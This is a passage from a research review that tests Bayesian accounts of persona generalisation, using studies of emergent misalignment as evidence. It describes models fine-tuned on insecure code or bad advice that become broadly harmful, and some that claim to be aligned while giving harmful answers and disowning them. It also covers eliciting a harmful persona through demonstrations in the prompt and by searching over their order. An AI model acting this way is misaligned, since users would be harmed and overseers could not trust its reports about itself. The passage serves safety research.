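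The format of the data mattered too. Rewriting harmful advice as code, with the content unchanged, reduced misalignment, and rewriting insecure code as advice increased it. On average, the code versions were about half as effective at causing misalignment. The internal direction of misalignment also differed by dataset. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly at right angles. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf found that three misaligned models shared almost the same direction, but all three had trained on bad advice.

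Li and colleagues also compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were given either an evil system prompt or eight examples of evil answers. A negative number in the table means that the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the insecure-code data.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
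| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to a general evil persona. This matters for the Bayesian account because, if training and prompts both moved the log-odds of one persona, equal movements should produce the same pattern of harm across questions, and in most of these models they didn't. But in Olmo the evil system prompt matched fine-tuning almost exactly, which the average across models hides. The demonstrations were also open-ended questions, which are far from code, and three of the four models behaved worse on prompts far from code. For the demonstrations column, distance from the demonstrations would have been a fairer measure than distance from code.

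Similarity and personas can also jointly explain how fine-tuning generalizes. A Bayesian learner whose prior allows the Assistant's character to vary between settings would transfer more of what it learned to similar settings. This would produce the distance pattern, and the learner would treat harmful advice as stronger evidence than harmful code about ordinary conversation. The distance results therefore count against a single global persona weight. They don't show that the model has no representation of character, and Nadaf's interventions suggest that it has one.

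### Must a shift in the prior have a slope of one?

The straight line that *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found between rates inside and outside the training domain has the form

Φ⁻¹(rate outside the training domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside it)

where Φ⁻¹, the probit transformation, converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. After training across all layers, five models fell roughly on one line for each of 14 pairs of domains. For sycophancy, the line was close to equal rates inside and outside the training domain. For unsafe advice, the slope β was mostly below one.

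A single shift in the prior need not raise both rates equally, so the slope need not be one. Suppose each question has its own starting log-odds for the bad behaviour, these log-odds are normally distributed within each domain, and the model misbehaves on a question when its log-odds are positive. If training adds the same number of nats to every question's log-odds, the slope equals the standard deviation of the starting log-odds inside the training domain divided by the standard deviation outside it.

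In the next table, the starting log-odds average −4 with a standard deviation of 2 inside the domain, and −8 with a standard deviation of 4 outside it.

| Nats added to every question | Rate inside the domain | Rate outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 16% |
| 8 | 97.7% | 50% |

The slope is 0.5 even though training shifted every question equally, so a slope below one is compatible with a single shift. If only a fraction t of the shift reaches the other domain, the slope becomes t times the ratio of the spreads. A slope of one therefore doesn't prove a single shift, because partial transfer can offset a difference in spread.

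Comparing runs that train different layers is more informative because the questions stay the same, and so do the initial spreads. Training only the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for do-it-yourself advice, while training only the last three gave 0.37. A single prior shift predicts the same slope for both. If training did not change the spreads, training the late layers transferred about 59% as much of the shift to do-it-yourself advice as training the early ones. Weight decay and smaller low-rank updates, both common ways to restrain fine-tuning, barely changed the slope, so they mostly reduced how much the model learned.

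The straight line is some evidence that training shifts each question's log-odds rather than changing one global probability of the bad persona. Suppose it did change one global probability, and the bad persona always gave unsafe advice on medicine but did so half the time elsewhere. Unsafe-advice rates of 10%, 50% and 90% on medicine would then correspond to 5%, 25% and 45% elsewhere. After the probit transformation, the line would bend, with its slope falling from 0.76 over the first half of that range to 0.43 over the second. Noisy data could hide a bend of this size, though.

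The line also has limited use for prediction. When fitted without one model, it explained a median of 94% of the variation in that model's sycophancy in other domains, but only 67% for unsafe advice. The slope from sports to medical advice was 0.16 for OLMo 3 7B and 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

### How coherent the new persona is

If fine-tuning selects a character, the character's account of itself should roughly fit its behaviour, unless the character lies. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, using versions of Qwen 2.5 32B fine-tuned on six harmful datasets. They asked each model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fit it better. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. Models trained on insecure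 code, legal advice or security advice picked the aligned one every time.

Yet the models that called themselves aligned were often just as harmful. Judged by the worst of ten answers to each question, the legal model was harmful on 92% of questions, the security model on 97%, and the insecure-code model on 65%. The models also disowned their harmful answers. Asked to choose between its own answer and a substitute, the insecure-code model chose its own 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful.

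Weckauff and colleagues suggest that these datasets strengthened harmful traits without strengthening the traits that govern self-description. The Bayesian account can explain this result, but it could also explain the opposite one. A defender could say that training on quietly insecure code selects a deceiver, who would naturally claim to be aligned. If the model had confessed instead, the defender could say that training had selected an openly malicious character. To predict which will happen, one would have to rate how deceptive each dataset is before training. The three datasets that produced open admissions also came from one research group, and the other three came from elsewhere, so differences in how the groups built them could explain the split.

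### Damage to the repertoire

Reweighting changes which character the Assistant is but should leave the other characters intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct. They had models play 100 personas, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and answer a questionnaire about moral judgements ten times in each role. In each of four model families, they tested the original model and separate versions fine-tuned on insecure and secure code.

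Answers became more extreme after insecure-code training. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. The repeatability of answers within a role also fell, by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. The models still did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

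A higher prior on a malicious Assistant doesn't obviously change how a tour guide would rate respect for authority. It might if the malicious Assistant were playing the tour guide badly, but the original models gave a different pattern of answers when they role-played toxic characters. That supports Costa and Vicente's view that fine-tuning changes more than the choice of character.

They also measured how many directions in Qwen3-235B's activations carry the differences between 1,000 personas. Moving every persona equally towards a darker one wouldn't change this number. At the final layer, it fell by 10.5% after insecure-code training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point. As they acknowledge, reweighting can be more complicated than a uniform move, so even the final-layer result doesn't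 rule it out.

It is uncertain how much of the damage comes from the harmful content, because training on secure code caused much of it too. Qwen3's coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after training on secure code and to 51.2 after training on insecure code. After training with a gentler recipe on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, the differences between personas' average answers grew by 4–16%, compared with 37–112% for insecure code under the original recipe. Repeatability fell by 38–47% after the harmful advice and by 26% after good medical advice.

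Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that could separate reweighting from collapse. They would fine-tune a model on harmful data while penalizing changes in how it answers the questionnaires in character, then test it on new personas and questions. If the Assistant still became broadly harmful while the other characters stayed intact, reweighting could happen without collapse.

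## Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

Much of the evidence so far consists of curves that a Bayesian formula can fit, or results that can be explained in Bayesian terms after the fact. Some experiments test whether models follow Bayes' rule, either by checking that a model's predictions agree with each other or by setting a problem with an exact Bayesian answer. Most of these experiments use coin flips, because nobody can calculate the correct probability for a question about a model's dispositions, such as whether an assistant is secretly malicious.

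### A forecast that should not drift

Suppose an unfamiliar coin lands heads three times in four tosses. A Bayesian who started with every bias equally likely now gives heads a probability of 4/6 on the next toss. Another head would raise that to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by their forecast probabilities, these average (2/3) · (5/7) + (1/3) · (4/7) = 2/3, the same as before the toss. This is the martingale property, which the posterior of an exact mixture also has. A model's forecast, averaged over its own predictions, shouldn't drift, because tosses it generates itself carry no new information about the coin.

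*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the property with a drug trial. A company has results for the first 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model's average forecast for patient 100 differs from its forecast for patient 51, the model has added information about the drug that was not in the results.

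Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence for 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the share of heads drifted, and whether each generated flip was as closely related to distant later flips as to the next one. On the short continuations, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3 mostly passed, while GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Models failed more often on the long continuations. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tried except GPT-3.5 clearly failed their main test, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a list of invented patients. They concluded that they had falsified the Bayesian hypothesis.

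These particular failures occurred in models from 2023 or earlier, which are now out of date. Long continuations are also a harsh test. If a model has a 1% chance of going off task at each step, it will do so at least once in about 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues make this point and rely mainly on short continuations.

A different prior can't explain the models' failure. Replacing a uniform prior with one that expects heads about 8% of the time changed the range of acceptable results by only about 0.0001, because the first 50 flips already far outweighed the prior. But the test assumes that the flips are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A language model gives a probability to every whole text, so its forecast for the 100th flip always averages correctly over the flips in between. The models failed the further requirement that the 51st and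 100th flips have the same forecast, which holds if one unchanging coin produced them all. The result therefore rules out exact inference about a fixed coin, but not inference about a coin that might change. A model that allows for a change of speaker would fail a persona version of the test in the same way.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later found a milder problem. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from separate runs into the prompt removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning the model against drift reduced it without lowering accuracy. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

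*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the principle to written reasoning. If we can predict from a model's first opinion that its reasoning will strengthen that opinion, the model isn't responding to what it finds as it reasons.

Passing these tests wouldn't show that a model carries out inference, either. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. After k reds in n draws, the chance of red is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A Bayesian with a uniform prior would make exactly the same forecast, but the urn has no beliefs. A network that copied earlier answers in proportion to their frequency could likewise behave as if it updated. Knowing that a model behaves this way is enough to predict its behaviour, but doesn't explain how the network works.

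### Where a model starts and how fast it moves

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate a bad prior from bad updating. To measure the prior, they asked models for a coin flip in 50 wordings, with no earlier flips in the prompt. Every model favoured heads. When told that the coin was biased, base models still put heads at about 60–80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. Post-trained models did somewhat better, especially when told that the coin always or never landed heads.

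Actual flips had much more effect. Three were enough to improve the estimates noticeably, although even 100 didn't bring Llama 3.1 8B all the way to the right answer. Gupta and colleagues then showed models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 25% of the time. Bayesian updating that weighed all flips equally didn't match the models' predictions. A version that discounted older evidence matched them better. In this version, each new flip multiplies the weight of everything before it, including the prior, by a number γ.

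| Model | γ, base | γ, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors and that the updating is broadly sound. That seems generous given these values of γ. Under this rule, all past flips together count for at most 1/(1 − γ) flips, about eight for the base Llama and two for the post-trained one. Some forgetting was reasonable because the coin changed halfway through, but a memory of two flips is very short. Post-training also changed γ in all three pairs, and not always in the same direction. In these models it altered the response to evidence as well as the prior, so the claim that training changes only the prior fails even for coin flips.

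A model's current forecast also doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a probability of 50%, but one more head should raise the first forecast to 60% and the second only to 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this firmness in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They showed the models 64 flips, either as a list or as a count of heads and tails, then added new flips and worked out how many new flips carried the same weight as the old belief.

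An ideal Bayesian would give the old belief the weight of 64 flips, whether the flips came as a list or as a count. Across the models, its weight was 20 to 53 flips for a list and 9 to 151 for a count. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. If a model first wrote the counts out in its reasoning, though, the weight was 58 to 67 for both forms. How much evidence a model gets from a text therefore depends on how the text is written and whether the model works through it.

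The effect of the evidence also depended on the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, a list of 64 flips strongly affected the prediction of the next flip, while a stated rate had almost no effect. When Li and colleagues asked for an explicit estimate instead, stated rates moved the smaller models much more than lists did. A Bayesian should answer both questions from the same posterior. This dependence on the question helps explain why the base models in the earlier experiment seemed to ignore what they were told about the coin.

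In two 8-billion-parameter models, steering produced an answer that did not hold up against new evidence. Sixteen new coin flips wiped out the steering vector's effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. This is a problem for Bigelow and colleagues' treatment of steering as a change to the prior if a persona comes in degrees, as a coin's bias does. Two models could then show the persona equally often at first and still lose it at very different speeds in response to a prompt. The problem would not arise with only two rival personas, because the log-odds would determine how a Bayesian responds to any further evidence.

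### Updates of the right sign and the wrong size

Coin problems judge a model against likelihoods chosen by the experimenter, but the model could reasonably have different ones. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by taking every term from the model itself. For example, they measured the probability a model assigned to "Jane Austen" as someone's favourite author, before and after the person remarked that they liked social observers. They also measured the probability it assigned to that remark coming from an Austen fan and from a Shakespeare fan. Bayes' rule requires the log-odds of Austen over Shakespeare to change by exactly the log-likelihood ratio, so the test has no free parameters.

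In 6,460 comparisons of this kind, the correlation between the actual and required changes ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was usually higher for larger models. But every model updated too little, shifting by 0.3 to 0.5 nats for each nat of evidence, as calculated from its own probabilities. Even in the better models, about a quarter of the updates went in the wrong direction, compared with the half expected from guessing.

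A model that updates too little would still adopt a persona, but only after more evidence. At Llama 3.1 8B's rate of 0.46 nats per nat of evidence, the persona in the worked example would become the most probable at the fourteenth demonstration instead of the seventh. Imran and colleagues tested only pretrained models of up to 15 billion parameters. The models' updates fell further short for unlikely evidence, so the sentences used in the tests may explain part of the shortfall.

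*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven post-trained models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, one coin flip per turn and asked them to predict the next. The small models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often overshot towards 0 or 100%. The small models' predictions also differed depending on whether the flips arrived one at a time or all at once.

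Unlike the coin flips, another of their tasks tests whether behaviour follows the posterior. The models had to work out which of four types of film-watcher had given a series of ratings, then predict that person's rating of a new film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions didn't reliably improve, even though the predicted rating should depend on the type.

Long interactions may widen that gap. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates about their opponents became less consistent with Bayes' rule as a game went on. In the early rounds, the beliefs researchers read from a model's internal activity followed the rule much more closely than the beliefs the model stated.

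These results show that the models tested do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. They are compatible with the claim that evidence usually shifts a model in the right direction, which is enough to expect that more demonstrations of a persona will make that persona more likely. To calculate how many demonstrations are needed, a developer would have to measure how much each one shifts that model in that format.

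### Order

If evidence is exchangeable, its order should not affect the posterior, because the posterior depends on a sum. Under the forgetful rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted, order matters strongly. Suppose a model with γ = 0.88 starts from a uniform prior and sees ten heads followed by ten tails. Its forecast for heads is 22%, but it would be 78% if the tails came first. A Bayesian who assumes the coin's bias is fixed would forecast 50% in both cases.

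Other experiments found that early evidence counts for more. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral filler. In four of the models tested, it moved the stated belief furthest when it came first. Letting Qwen3 reason in writing reduced the bias by only about 0.1 nats. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model reached different final beliefs when it saw identical observations in different orders, while a Gaussian process always reached the same one. Models give more weight to early evidence in some tasks and to late evidence in others, so a single correction for position won't fix how they update.

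In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference but argue that the departure from it is often small. They measure it by a model's extra log loss compared with an ideal Bayesian. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5 14B. They also prove that a model's average loss over all orders equals the loss it would have if it averaged its predictions across orders, plus a penalty for reading the evidence in only one order.

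They traced much of the order effect to positional encoding, the part of a network that marks each token's position. Restarting the position count at each example made Qwen2.5 7B's predictions vary about 21 times less with the order of the examples and raised its log loss slightly. Small networks trained without positional encoding showed no order effect.

A low loss would be weak evidence of Bayesian updating if a non-Bayesian method did equally well, so Chlon and colleagues compared the models with a predictor that uses only the frequencies observed so far. After four coin flips, the models' predictions were clearly closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequency-based ones. By 256 flips the difference had disappeared, because the two methods then agree. When the comparison was with a predictor that adds one imaginary observation of each outcome, neither method was consistently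 closer to the models, but that predictor is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior.

This defence limits the account to averages, which offer little reassurance in safety work. Someone trying to bring out a harmful persona would try many orders and keep the one that worked best. A model with a small average penalty could still have a few orders in which the persona becomes dominant much sooner than the formula predicts.

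### The same examples in training and in the prompt

An ideal Bayesian would learn the same thing from a sentence whether it appeared in training or in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset named fictional celebrities and then described them, for example by saying which film Daphne Barrington had directed. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the matching name from four options.

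The model was nearly always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was nearly always wrong and did worse than the untrained model, which was guessing. The fine-tuned model preferred names that had appeared as answers during training, regardless of the question.

This refutes the one-for-one prediction, at least for facts. It also counts against the weaker version, in which a training example is worth some fixed number of examples in the prompt. A different number would make the fine-tuned model slower to learn the reversed fact, but wouldn't make it confidently choose the wrong person.

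The gap between fine-tuning and prompting depended on the material. On invented facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, where many sentences were related, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, but putting the data in the prompt still worked better overall. Both methods struggled when the data gave only one fact about a category. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model draw inferences from the data in its prompt and then added these to the training set, fine-tuning often did as well as prompting or better. This suggests that a model fine-tuned on a sentence stores it without inferring what follows from it.

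Fine-tuning doesn't always generalise worse than in-context learning. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes. When they matched the models and the number of examples, fine-tuned models could generalise well to unfamiliar test sets. Neither study looked at personas.

### Emergent misalignment without training

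For personas, the closest comparison is emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues showed that bad examples in a prompt can cause it with no change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, then asked which features of the prompt matter. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions designed to reveal broad misalignment. The advice appeared either as earlier answers in a pattern for the model to continue or, in the same words, as documents to consult.

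For both subjects, the advice produced misaligned answers about 30% of the time when presented as demonstrations and less than 1% of the time when presented as documents. Removing every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime changed little. The rate was then 28.6% after the financial demonstrations and 1.1% after the documents. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced which answer found a similar gap.

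The effect varied between models. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 percentage points for financial advice, and several of the other models Liu and colleagues tested showed none. With only eight examples, we can't tell whether those models don't update on such evidence or have a prior that would take many more examples to overcome.

The gap between demonstrations and documents fits the Bayesian account. It resembles the difference Vetter and colleagues found between training on web documents about villains and training on harmful answers in the Assistant's voice. However, when Liu and colleagues told the model to keep to the style and attitude of the text, misalignment after the documents rose from 0% to 68%. The model may have been following the instruction without changing what it infers about its character.

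So the two routes agree in direction, but the amounts are hard to reconcile. If misaligned answers start at 1 in 1,000, eight demonstrations that raise them to 30% add about 6 nats to the log-odds, or 0.76 each. The original insecure-code fine-tuning used 6,000 examples to reach 20% on its selected questions, which from the same starting rate is about 5.5 nats, or less than 0.001 each. By this estimate, one example in the prompt had the effect of roughly 800 in training, but the models, subjects and questions all differed, so the figure is only an illustration. Measuring the real ratio would require giving one model the same examples by both routes, for several personas.

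The breadth of the harm seems to differ as well. In Gemini, the demonstrations did almost as much harm on unrelated questions as on the full set, while the harm from fine-tuning shrank as the questions became less like the training data. This is further evidence against a single persona weight, though it comes from different models.

### Can anything refute the account?

Critics say that Bayes' rule can fit almost any curve if the priors and likelihoods are chosen freely. For a single curve, they are right. Let L(n) be a persona's log-odds after n demonstrations, whatever process produced them. If the prior log-odds are L(0) and the nth demonstration adds L(n) − L(n − 1), Bayes' rule reproduces the curve exactly. The formulas used in practice have fewer parameters, but rival formulas fit the same learning curves about equally well.

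The freedom disappears when we consider the texts a model could have read but didn't. Under each persona, the probabilities of all possible texts must add up to one, so if some texts favour the persona, others must count against it. The martingale test checks a consequence of this for exchangeable data. The test by Imran and colleagues is stricter in another way, because it measures the likelihoods before looking at the update. Models failed both tests, which at least shows that the exact version of the account can be wrong.

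A defender of the Bayesian account can respond to each failure by adding an assumption, such as that the coin might change, that the speaker might be quoting, or that each context has its own prior. These assumptions may be justified, since real documents do change speaker. But they make the account less predictive unless the defender estimates their parameters in one condition, holds them fixed and predicts the results in another. Bigelow and colleagues did this for nearby steering strengths. The small labelling networks passed a harder test, in which a change in the prior predicted how long they took to switch rules.

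The changing coin could be tested in the same way. One could fit γ to a model's predictions on one set of flips, then show the model ten heads and ten tails in both orders. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and a uniform prior, the forecast of heads should be about 22% when the heads come first and 78% when they come last. If the model's forecasts were 45% and 55%, a defender of the Bayesian account couldn't then choose another γ.
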